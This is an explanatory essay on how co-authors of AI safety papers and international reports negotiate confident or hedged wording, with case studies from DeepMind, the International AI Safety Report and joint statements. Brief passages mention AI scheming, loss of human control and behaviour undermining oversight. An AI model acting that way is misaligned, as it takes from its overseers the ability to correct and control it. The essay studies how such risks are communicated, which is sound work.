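Authors usually edit a draft in turn. Suppose it contains a bold sentence, such as "This method will make oversight reliable", and each co-author who reads it has an independent 20% chance of softening it. If nobody strengthens a softened sentence, the chance that the bold version remains after n co-authors have read it is 0.8ⁿ.

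| Readers | Chance that the bold sentence survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

Papers don't seem to work like this. If they did, those with thirty authors would contain almost no bold sentences, but Pei and Jurgens reported that findings from larger teams sounded slightly more certain.

Other large studies don't settle whether stated certainty rises or falls with the number of authors. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, applied Pei and Jurgens's certainty model to the concluding sentences of abstracts in ten fields, including computer science. They scored each paper by its least certain concluding sentence, so a single hedge could lower the score. Even so, most of the yearly correlations between certainty and the number of authors were small from 1970 to 2020.

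A study of medical abstracts gives some support to the hedging model. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) examined the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts of observational studies, in which researchers observe patients without assigning treatments. Such studies can show that a drug and recovery go together, but they can less easily show that one caused the other. Larger teams were less likely to draw a causal conclusion, after adjustments for the journal, the study design and hundreds of topics. Wang and Yu didn't count "may cause" as causal, so a causal conclusion would no longer count as one if a co-author added "may" to it.

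The effect is much weaker than the model predicts, though. If Wang and Yu used the natural logarithm of team size, doubling the number of authors lowers the odds of a causal conclusion by about 6%. In the model, going from five readers to ten lowers the odds of a bold sentence by about 75%. Wang and Yu suggest that larger teams discuss their conclusions from more perspectives. But they did not measure how strong each study's evidence was, so the effect may also arise because larger teams chose harder questions.

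Small changes to the model bring it closer to these results. The simplest is to drop the assumption that every co-author reads carefully. If people feel less responsible for the wording as the team grows, each one's chance of softening the sentence might fall to 1/n in a team of n. With five readers, that chance is still 20%, and the sentence survives 33% of the time. With thirty, it is about 3%, and the sentence survives 36% of the time, so inattention alone can cancel the effect of having more readers.

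Deference to the lead author could also keep a bold sentence in a paper. If only two people feel entitled to change the framing, and each has a 20% chance of softening the sentence, it stays bold 64% of the time, however many others sign. A lead or senior author may also restore claims that co-authors have weakened. If each reader has a 20% chance of softening a bold sentence and a 10% chance of making a softened one bold again, the share of bold sentences settles at about a third as more people read the draft.

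Larger teams may also have better evidence, as Pei and Jurgens suggest. Suppose a team of thirty has run an experiment so convincing that each reader has only a 2% chance of wanting a hedge. The bold sentence then stays unhedged 55% of the time, compared with 33% for a team of five with a weaker result and more doubtful readers.

The results may also depend on which part of the paper the researchers studied. All three studies used abstracts, and Thelwall found weaker claims in the discussion sections of most of the journals studied. A co-author who loses an argument over the abstract may get a paragraph on limitations later in the paper. Editing histories could help separate these explanations because they would show how many people changed a sentence, not just how many signed the paper.

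### Does discussion make people more accurate, or only surer?

So far the five authors have kept their original credences, but real co-authors talk, which can change what they believe. In three studies published in 1995, Heath and Gonzalez found that people became more overconfident in their knowledge when they interacted with others. The best-fitting explanation was "rationale construction", in which people become surer of a choice because they have to explain or justify it. Writing a safety proposal involves a lot of explaining and justifying.

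Groups can be more accurate than individuals and still be overconfident. In *Group decision making*, Collins describes research in which groups estimated quantities better than individuals did, but gave ranges so much narrower that they were about as overconfident. Collins also cites Sniezek and Henry's finding that 98% of participants placed their group's judgements in the top half for accuracy.

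Working together can also make people less open to outsiders. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes experiments by Minson and Mueller in which people made estimates alone or in pairs, then saw other people's answers and could revise. The pairs gave too little weight to the outside answers, and after revising they were no more accurate than individuals. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* cites a reply whose title includes the claim that groups discount outside information "because they should". Some discounting is justified, because a pair's estimate already combines two opinions. If everyone is equally well informed, an individual should give one outside opinion half the weight, and a pair should give it a third. Minson and Mueller's pairs seem to have discounted more than that, since giving the outside answers more weight would have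 improved their estimates.

Confident people can also mislead a group. The psychologist Koriat simulated pairs of people who never spoke, always taking the more confident member's answer (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2012). This was usually more accurate than the better member alone. But people were more confident in widely shared answers, whether or not those were right, so when most people were wrong, the method did worse than the better member. A team that lets its most confident author write the sentence runs the same risk, particularly if the whole field shares a mistaken assumption. Blanchard, Jackson and Kleitman (2020), in *Collective decision making reduces metacognitive control and increases error rates*, found that deciding in pairs led to more errors, particularly among overconfident people.

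Discussion fares better in other experiments. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a live event at which people answered questions alone, then briefly discussed them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four group answers was closer to the truth than the average of 1,400 individual ones. However, this result comes from averaging four separate groups, whereas a paper reports the conclusion of one.

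The best evidence that teams can improve probability estimates comes from a forecasting tournament on world events. Mellers and colleagues found that working in teams improved both calibration and resolution (how well forecasters separate events that happen from those that don't). The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right, which is feedback that researchers rarely get on safety proposals.

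In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers Silver and Mellers explained that discussion is more likely to help a group when the members with better initial answers are also more confident. When the worse-informed members are surer, discussion can pull everyone toward their mistakes. ScienceAlert reports that in three experiments with 900 people, groups that broke a question into parts and reasoned through them did better than groups that mainly swapped guesses. Co-authors arguing over whether to write "likely" or "very likely" are close to swapping guesses. They might do better to make separate estimates of whether the results are sound and whether they will generalize.

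Most of these experiments used questions with known answers and people who worked together only briefly. Co-authors may spend months on a problem, have chosen one another partly because they agree, and have a stake in the answer. Those differences could make the rise in confidence larger or smaller. If confidence does rise among co-authors, a team's final wording may match what all five authors have come to believe and still express more confidence than their evidence warrants.

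## What do multi-author AI safety papers reveal about how their wording was settled?

The same five credences can lead to very different sentences, depending on how a team settles its wording. Public evidence of how teams did this for real AI safety papers is scattered. Some teams list who drafted the text and who only contributed. One team published two versions of the same paper, so readers can compare them sentence by sentence. A few authors have later explained what they meant by a phrase or what they personally thought. None of this evidence records what each author believed at the time. It can show that the wording changed or who was in charge of it, but rarely why.

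### Two drafters and fifteen other names

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that would give AI systems something close to a mathematical guarantee of safety. Each method has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation.

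"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ends with a note that divides its 17 authors into three tiers. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse were the lead drafters. Six people are "core authors", including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and nine are "contributing authors", two of whom also coordinated the project. The note doesn't explain how core authors' work differed from contributing authors' or how the group approved the text, but it does show that drafting was mostly delegated. One sentence in the conclusion begins "We believe the GS agenda is crucial" (GS stands for "guaranteed safe"). One or two people probably wrote that sentence, and at least fifteen others let it stand.

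Many of the others probably believed it anyway. The introduction cites seven earlier research programmes as central examples of the approach, and Dalrymple and all six core authors had written or co-written one of them. In the acknowledgements, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark say they discovered at the Bletchley Summit, the British government's 2023 meeting on AI safety, how similar their programmes were. They call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". These authors agreed before they wrote together, as one would expect if the confident wording reflects real belief. They also had a reason to promote the approach, since each was arguing for a version of his own programme and the paper includes a call for "substantially more attention and resources".

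"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not state the same confidence throughout. The abstract promises to argue for "the necessity of this approach" and "the inadequacy of the main alternative approaches". The discussion allows that the approach "may not be the only route" to such guarantees, because researchers might learn to extract understandable rules from a trained system and prove things about them directly. In the conclusion, the approach "may be necessary", is "crucial" and offers "a promising path". Someone who reads only the abstract will see the strongest version, much as Thelwall found for most of the journals in his study. A doubtful co-author may have insisted on the sentence about other routes, but a careful drafter working alone could also have written it, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show how the wording was settled.

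The definition of the approach is a more interesting place to look for compromise. A system qualifies if its guarantee is a proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation, "or other comparable assurance". Authors who disagree about which of these will work can all sign that definition. Suppose one author gives full proofs a 30% chance of succeeding and probability bounds 5%, while another gives proofs 5% and bounds 30%. If each treats the two methods as independent, both authors arrive at the same chance that at least one will work:

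1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

Two co-authors can write a sentence about a whole family of methods that matches both of their credences exactly, even though they disagree about every method in it. Making a claim broader can therefore win agreement just as hedging does, but counting hedges won't detect it. A funder who reads that the family is promising and pays only for research on proofs may be backing something that half the team expects to fail. There is no evidence that Dalrymple and colleagues chose their definition for this reason, and a paper that aims to group related approaches needs a broad definition anyway.

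### "Will pose" and "may soon pose"

Bengio and Russell also signed a joint warning about AI that exists in two public versions. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) described risks from advanced AI systems, including an irreversible loss of human control, and called for more safety research and stronger regulation. Its 24 authors called it a "short consensus paper", as did Russell's research centre at Berkeley in its announcement, CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023).

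Seven months later *Science* published a revised version titled "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". An online discussion of it, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, quotes it at enough length for a partial comparison.

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of control | Advanced autonomous systems "will pose unprecedented control challenges" | AI "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" |
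| Systems with undesirable goals | "we may be unable to keep them in check" | The same words |
| Progress beyond human level | No fundamental reason for it to slow or halt | The same claim, slightly reworded |
| Existing rules for AI | "no comparable governance frameworks are currently in place" | Frameworks are "far less developed" than in other fields |
| Access for outsiders | Regulators "need access" to advanced systems before deployment | Regulators "can and should require" developers to give external auditors access from the start of development |

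The verb in the first row could change from "will" to "may" without anyone changing their mind, because the two sentences make different claims. The 2023 sentence is about advanced autonomous systems, whenever they arrive, and the 2024 sentence is about AI in general and adds "soon". Suppose an author is 95% sure that advanced autonomous systems would be very hard to control and 60% sure that they will arrive soon. That author could sincerely write "will" in the first sentence and, since the chance of both is 57%, "may soon" in the second.

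The sentence about existing rules may have changed just because events had made the old version harder to defend by May 2024. President Biden signed an executive order on AI six days after the preprint appeared, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024.

In the last row, the authors asked for more in 2024 than in 2023. They also became more definite about why AI systems might pursue unintended goals, writing that training data "never captures all relevant situations". The text didn't weaken throughout, as one would expect if the revision had mainly consisted of doubtful co-authors cutting whatever they couldn't accept. Referees or the journal's editors could have asked for both the softer forecast and the fuller explanation, or the authors may have had second thoughts. Without the reviews or the drafts in between, outsiders can't tell which of these explains any particular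 edit.

The use of the word "consensus" also changed. In 2023 it described the paper. The abstract of the *Science* version instead says that researchers lack a consensus about how to manage extreme risks. Both statements can be true, because two dozen people can agree among themselves while their field as a whole does not. But a policymaker who saw the 2023 label could easily have thought that AI researchers in general agreed.

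### Who approved the final text?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" but died in March 2024, about two months before *Science* published it. In the online discussion, one reader worried that later edits might have introduced claims Kahneman would not have endorsed. The reply was that he had approved the manuscript after peer review, though before the editors' comments, and so had approved "all substantial content".

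In a separate exchange, one of the paper's authors said that, as far as they could remember, the others hadn't had another round of approval for the final edits either. Like Kahneman, most of his living co-authors had therefore approved a late version and trusted whoever was handling the last changes.

This is the clearest case of delegation among these papers because someone involved described it. How much it mattered is less clear, since editors' late changes are often minor and the remark is one person's recollection. The available evidence doesn't show whether the change from "will pose" to "may soon pose" came before or after the version that everyone saw. A strict reading of the medical editors' authorship rules would have required another round of approval.

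Participants in the discussion also disagreed about what being listed as an author means. One pointed out that it can mean either contributing to a paper or endorsing it, and thought Kahneman had probably done more endorsing than contributing. For a warning meant to influence governments, endorsement may be most of what a famous name adds. If so, the list of names shows that 24 people found the text acceptable, and it would be a mistake to treat it as 24 separate assessments of the risk.

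### A company's approach and its lead author's opinion

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Of its 30 authors, Rohin Shah is listed first, followed by 23 "core contributors" in alphabetical order by first name, and then six others, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Alphabetical order avoids disputes over rank but hides who wrote what. It gives readers less information than the tiers in the guaranteed safe AI paper, which at least identify the drafters.

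*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states moderate confidence, presenting its approach as "exploratory" and likely to change. The first line of defence is training methods that give people better oversight of what a system does. The paper says these "can help to build an aligned model", meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. The second is to monitor the system and restrict access to it, in case the training fails. The paper describes the arrival date of powerful AI as "highly uncertain" but considers 2030 plausible.

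They also write that some approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They mostly chose methods that developers can apply to current systems quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues leaned towards approaches with stronger guarantees, arguing that tests alone can't provide enough assurance. Both teams want a mixture of methods and say that safety measures should be available at any time, but they evidently disagreed about where to put their effort, and their papers differ accordingly. This counts against the strong form of the claim about negotiation, that wording reveals almost nothing about belief. A reader of the two papers can correctly infer which kind of method each team prefers, but not how likely either team thinks its method is to work.

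Shah's later comments online show how easily readers can misjudge a phrase in the paper. The paper describes its approach as covering several kinds of AI system while "setting aside goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence as future work". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. A critic took the phrase as an admission that the approach doesn't deal with a superintelligence that turns against its developers. Shah replied that, as far as he recalled, the phrase was meant to refer to other new risks, not misalignment. He thought the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, though he expected problems he hadn't foreseen.

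The critic's reading was reasonable. The sentence at issue follows a statement that the paper is about AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults, and elsewhere the authors say they are deferring more powerful capabilities to the future. If Shah's recollection is right, a careful reader would have underestimated the lead author's optimism about the reach of these methods. In that case, the paper's stated confidence differed from at least one author's belief, but Shah's explanation suggests the cause was an unclear phrase. He didn't say that colleagues had bargained over it, and his own "could scale" gives no probability either.

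Shah also separated his own view from that of his employer, Google DeepMind (GDM). When the critic asked for a plan for superintelligence, Shah offered one that he held "personally (not necessarily GDM!)", which was to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to address them, and repeat. He had earlier objected to people saying that the company's plan was to have AI systems do the safety research, on the grounds that a statement about the company's plan is a statement about what the company believes, whatever the speaker thinks of the plan's chances. These remarks fit Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief well. The paper itself uses the same "we" for the company and the thirty authors.

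### Has the employer changed the wording?

A paper written in a company's voice is an obvious place to look for the company's influence. Reuters reported cases in 2020 in which Google asked for a more positive tone. Google also has more at stake in a paper about the safety of its own systems than in most research.

The DeepMind authors do include unwelcome facts. They report that removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether "has so far remained elusive technically". They accept that their training methods will leave some gaps in practice, and they say that structural risks, which arise from the way many people and systems interact, are hard for a developer to address. If Google reviewed the paper for tone, it allowed these admissions, but a reviewer may still have removed something else. Finding out would require comparing the version submitted for clearance with the published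 one, as journalists did for one of the 2020 papers.

Shah's comments don't settle the question either, because he was a DeepMind researcher discussing DeepMind's work and had his own reasons to be careful. Employer influence on this paper is possible, but there is no direct evidence for or against it. The 2020 cases are the only ones in this group with evidence that a company asked for different wording.

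### "Could not" and "almost certainly"

A month after the approach paper, five of its authors and four colleagues published a safety case for Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The DeepMind researchers argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

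*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) compares the wording of the safety case's main claim in different places. In the abstract, the DeepMind researchers call the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm. In the diagram of the argument, the top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram omits both "almost certainly" and the restriction to scheming that the researchers often include in the text.

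Barrett and colleagues asked DeepMind about the top-level claim before starting their review, and they report that its broader scope was intentional. The DeepMind researchers assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, or even misaligned, but the diagram's wording didn't make this assumption obvious. The reviewers report no similar explanation for the missing "almost certainly", which may have been left out only because diagrams leave little room for qualifications.

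Dropping two words makes a real difference when the subject is safety. Suppose "almost certainly incapable" means a 99% chance that a model lacks the dangerous abilities, and a company makes the same claim about ten models in a row. If the ten judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Someone who took "could not" literally would put that chance at zero.

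The phrase "severe harm" is just as open to interpretation, because the safety case doesn't define it. In the approach paper, Shah and colleagues describe it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave society to decide where the line falls. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. An author who has human extinction in mind can be far surer that a model "could not" cause severe harm than one who has a billion-dollar software failure in mind, yet they could both approve the same diagram. It is unknown whether the nine authors differed in this way.

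The reviewers couldn't tell what the document was for. Each listed possible purposes, and the combined list had fourteen entries, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation. They thought it might have been part of the deployment decision or exploratory research. The document's purpose affects how to interpret its wording, because readers tolerate bold claims in exploratory research that they wouldn't accept from an engineer signing off a bridge.

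The claim in this case was ambiguous, and some of the ambiguity was cleared up when someone asked about it. The review offers no evidence that the authors negotiated over the claim or that Google's management altered it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that organizations act as the author of their safety cases and take responsibility for them. Readers would then know that "could not" was the company's commitment, without having to work out which of nine researchers believed it.

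### A method's inventor, four years later

Geoffrey Irving made his remarks about AI safety via debate in an interview, where he didn't need co-authors to agree to his wording. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue about a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that an honest system can expose a dishonest one's mistakes, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

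In 2022, on the podcast episode AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, the host asked what had happened to the idea. Irving was still working towards it and had not yet built the full system. His confidence depended on which part of the idea he was talking about:

- He was "still pretty confident" that future AI models would critique themselves, which he regarded as debate in its most general sense.
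- He thought it "still quite uncertain" whether the full method would work, and which versions of it would.
- He had changed his mind about the original set-up, in which the two machines talk and the human only judges at the end. "That's just not the right thing to do, obviously," he said, because people need to ask questions and reveal what they have misunderstood.

The sentence "debate is a promising approach" would express the first of these opinions accurately, but it would be vague about the second and misleading about the third. Irving could have sincerely written it alone in 2022. One person can use a vague sentence to cover several opinions, just as several people can use one to agree on wording.

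We can't tell from the interview what Irving believed in 2018. He said he had updated his view of the judge's role since the paper. In the meantime he had worked on related experiments, and Christiano and Beth Barnes had identified an obstacle they weren't sure how to overcome. He was also speaking only for himself, and we would need all three authors' opinions from 2018 to know whether the wording matched their beliefs. Judging by the interview, this is a case of a researcher learning more about his own idea, with no sign of negotiation.

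Debate has since become part of a company's official approach. Shah and colleagues illustrate how people might oversee systems more capable than themselves with the example of two copies of a model, each trained to point out flaws in the other's answers to a human judge. They write that methods of this kind break a hard question down into ones that "we hypothesize can be supervised". That wording is about right for a hypothesis, and it is close to what Irving said on his own. The paper has thirty authors, though, and at least some of them may have been much more confident or more doubtful than "hypothesize" suggests.

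## How is agreement reached in international AI reports and joint statements?

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit also asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The resulting *International AI Safety Report* is a consensus report with far more contributors than any paper in the last section. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The UK government has said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the report's guiding principles. However, governments don't have to approve the report line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

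### Who decides the wording

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 report, led by Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the sections. A combined draft then went to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had final responsibility for it.

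The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures* explains what happens when panel members disagree. Bengio and the secretariat, the staff who run the process, first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can ask for a published dissent note.

A single objector therefore can't remove a sentence, as they could under a veto rule, but they may still have some leverage. If a country's own nominee published a dissent, it could weaken the report's standing in that country, so a chair has a reason to soften a sentence that the rules would let him keep as written. How often this has happened is unknown.

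Panel membership is weak evidence of what a government thinks. The UK government's list of panel members from July 2025 includes a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 report doesn't name the United States among the countries represented. Readers can't safely infer that the US government rejected the findings or that the listed countries accepted them.

The 2026 report cautions against this kind of inference in its disclaimer, which states that the text "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work. The 2024 and 2025 disclaimers were the same but omitted "necessarily". Taken literally, they meant that Bengio was responsible for a report that did not represent his views. The newer wording is more accurate because the text presumably does match what some contributors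 think, though the disclaimer doesn't identify them.

### How the 2026 report words disagreement

The contributors had most reason to disagree about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The table lists phrases from the section on loss of control, the summary and the section on technical safeguards, along with what each phrase leaves open.

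| Wording in the 2026 report | What a reader learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Some experts consider such scenarios implausible" | Informed people doubt that it will happen | How many, and what probability they call implausible |
| Others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | Other informed people want preparation | Whether "sufficiently likely" means 1% or 50% |
| "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | The writers don't take a side on likelihood | Any range of probabilities |
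| "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | A firm judgement about systems at the end of 2025 | How soon it could stop being true |
| Layered safeguards "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes" | One safeguard may not be enough | Which outcomes, and whether several safeguards would be enough |
| "significant debate among experts" about two research methods | The methods' value is in dispute | Who is on which side, and how sure they are |

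One person could hold the views in both of the first two rows, though they look opposed. Someone who gives human extinction a 1% chance might well call it implausible and still think it merits a great deal of attention.

These sentences are also easy to agree on because they describe what experts think, not what AI will do. Suppose 29 members of a writing team put the chance of losing control at 1% and one puts it at 50%, while on another team 29 members say 50% and one says 1%. Every member of both teams could agree that "some experts consider such scenarios implausible." Readers therefore can't tell from a statement about unnamed experts where most of the team stands. The citations don't help much either. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are not, but these are examples from the literature, not a count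 of opinion.

Attributing views to "some experts" and "others" is partly a matter of policy. According to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. A writer following that instruction would use these phrases without any bargaining.

Bengio and colleagues do explain where the disagreement comes from, which is more useful than knowing that it exists. For control to be lost, AI systems would need the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Suppose an optimist gives each condition a 20% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, while a pessimist gives each 70%:

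0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Moderate differences in the component estimates produce a fortyfold difference in the overall estimate. A table of such estimates, even with a wide range in each cell, would have shown policymakers which disagreement mattered most. The report includes forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, but its section on loss of control gives no probabilities.

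The report says it is "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress could slow or stall, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. One contributor might give those outcomes probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and another 5%, 25% and 70%. Both could accept the sentence because it covers almost every possibility. The report also uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration, which make the possibilities more concrete but don't establish which is most likely.

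The writers are blunter about technical safeguards, stating in their own voice, not as the view of some experts, that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". They have direct evidence for this, including a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading AI models. A simple explanation for the difference is that they attributed opinions to experts where there was little to observe and stated findings plainly where there were experiments. If they had been softening everything by habit, they would probably have softened this sentence too.

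The writers hedge again when they discuss methods that might work later. They say researchers "are starting to develop potentially promising directions" on the root causes of misalignment. "Potentially" weakens "promising", which is already a weak commitment.

### A chair with views of his own

The "significant debate" in the table is about interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and formal verification (mathematically proving that a system is safe). Bengio and colleagues add that such proofs can't yet be scaled to large models. Two years earlier, Bengio and Russell had co-authored "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which favours this kind of proof and calls its approach "crucial".

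These positions are consistent, because a researcher can think an approach crucial while admitting that it doesn't work on large models yet. Either man's opinion may also have changed since 2024. But a reader could not have guessed from the 2026 wording that the report's chair and one of its senior advisers had been advocates of the approach. This gives some support to the middle form of the claim about negotiation, at least for these two contributors. Wording that doesn't reveal the chair's own views is also what one would want when his job is to summarize a field rather than promote his own programme.

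The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) opens with a note that Bengio signed in his own name. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model, and the note discusses what they might mean. Bengio wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of the tests was out of reach. It would be hard to get 96 contributors to agree on a sentence like that, since some of them may have expected the breakthrough, but a note in Bengio's name didn't need their agreement.

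### The dissent of 2024

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributors and ends with a page headed "Differing views". Only one of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, has notes on that page. In the first, he objects that the general tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that the text describes the future of AI as not predetermined, but thinks the language could suggest that the outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, which might lead policymakers to take less notice. In the second, he asks for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy, and calls the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

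Neither note disputes a finding or a probability. Seoighe's complaint about tone is about how confident the text seems to a reader. Checking individual sentences would not catch this problem, because each could be accurate while the whole text left a gloomier impression than he thought the evidence justified.

The other 31 members did not necessarily agree with everything. The contributors wrote in the same document that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A panel member with doubts could have considered them too small for a public note, or settled them with Bengio beforehand. The procedures allow only panel members to add dissent notes, so a writer or senior adviser with doubts would have had to raise them some other way.

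Later editions disclose less about disagreement. The 2025 report repeats the sentence about minor and major disagreements but has no section for differing views. The 2026 report has no such section either, and its introduction says only that contributors "differ on some points". Perhaps nobody asked for a note of disagreement, or the writers dealt with the objections in the text. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which left less to argue about. Reduced disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the experts now agree more.

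Their account of future progress changed in a similar way. In 2024, some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". By 2026, the summary gave the range of plausible outcomes but didn't mention the two groups. Readers of the earlier version could at least see that some experts held a strong opinion.

### Agreeing on what to study

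A group can avoid judging likelihood by agreeing on research priorities instead. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out such priorities for AI safety, following a conference in Singapore in April 2025. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio and Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented on it, in writing and in person, over several rounds. The aim was to capture points of "broad consensus".

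Suppose one participant puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and another at 40%. Both can agree that better tests for the danger are worth $10 million, so they can sign the same list of priorities without discussing their estimates. Song and colleagues removed two other likely sources of argument. They left out policy research, and they said their definitions of terms such as "alignment" only recorded their own usage, with "no claims whatsoever" to be better than anyone else's. They highlighted work that even competitors have an interest in sharing, comparing it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

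The second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out of a meeting in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". The contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. All of them gave their own views, not their employers', and they reported a "high level of expert agreement" on priorities.

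That agreement was probably easier to reach because participants could add items to the list without removing others. The 2026 document translates its priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking them. A participant who cares most about child safety loses nothing when someone else adds open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Participants would probably disagree if they had to divide a fixed budget, and a funder with $10 million to spend can't tell from the list how they would divide it.

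The Singapore group did make some judgements about risk. In July 2026 it wrote that AI behaviour which undermines human control was "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. In February, the International AI Safety Report had described "early signs of relevant capabilities", though it also reported that testing had become harder. The Singapore group's stronger wording may reflect five more months of evidence. It may also reflect the document's purpose, since its organizers wanted to drive investment in safety research.

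These documents share people and evidence, so treating each as a separate expert verdict would count some of both more than once. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 took much of its material from the report. Bengio chaired the report and sat on the Consensus's steering committee. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Consensus, was also in the report's writing group, and his fellow lead writer Sören Mindermann had advised Bengio on the report.

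### A proposal for voting

The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues intended their 2026 report to complement the panel's work on broader questions, such as human rights and fairness. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that such a body handle disagreement through notes of dissenting opinions and an advisory council. The council could change the report's wording if two thirds of its members approved each amendment. It would aim for consensus on the final text, but two thirds could approve it if necessary.

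The Oxford group argued that an AI panel would deal with matters beyond the scope of a traditional scientific body, and that the UN General Assembly already requires two thirds for its most important decisions. In a council of 30 under these rules, changing a sentence would take 20 votes, which would protect the drafters from a few objectors. No single member could block the whole report, but 11 together could, and they might demand a softer sentence in exchange for letting it through. These rules were an outside group's recommendations, so they are not evidence of how the UN panel settles its wording.

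### One sentence and many names

Joint statements are much shorter than these reports, and most people who sign them have no part in the drafting. The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

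The sentence doesn't give a probability or a date, explain how extinction would happen, or propose a policy. Each omission makes the sentence easier to sign. Suppose 100 researchers agree that a risk from AI deserves priority, but 40 worry only about losing control of AI systems, 40 only about people misusing them, and 20 about both.

| What the statement says | Who can sign |
|---|---|
| The risk deserves priority | 100 |
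| It deserves priority because we could lose control of AI | 60 |
| It deserves priority because people could misuse AI | 60 |
| It deserves priority for both reasons | 20 |

The shortest version attracts five times as many signatures as the longest, though nobody has changed their mind. The people who sign the shortest version might still disagree about what to do. Those who fear misuse may want to restrict access to powerful models, while those who fear losing control may want companies to stop building them. One policymaker reportedly pointed out that the 2023 statement didn't make clear whether its signatories wanted international cooperation or just more money for their own research.

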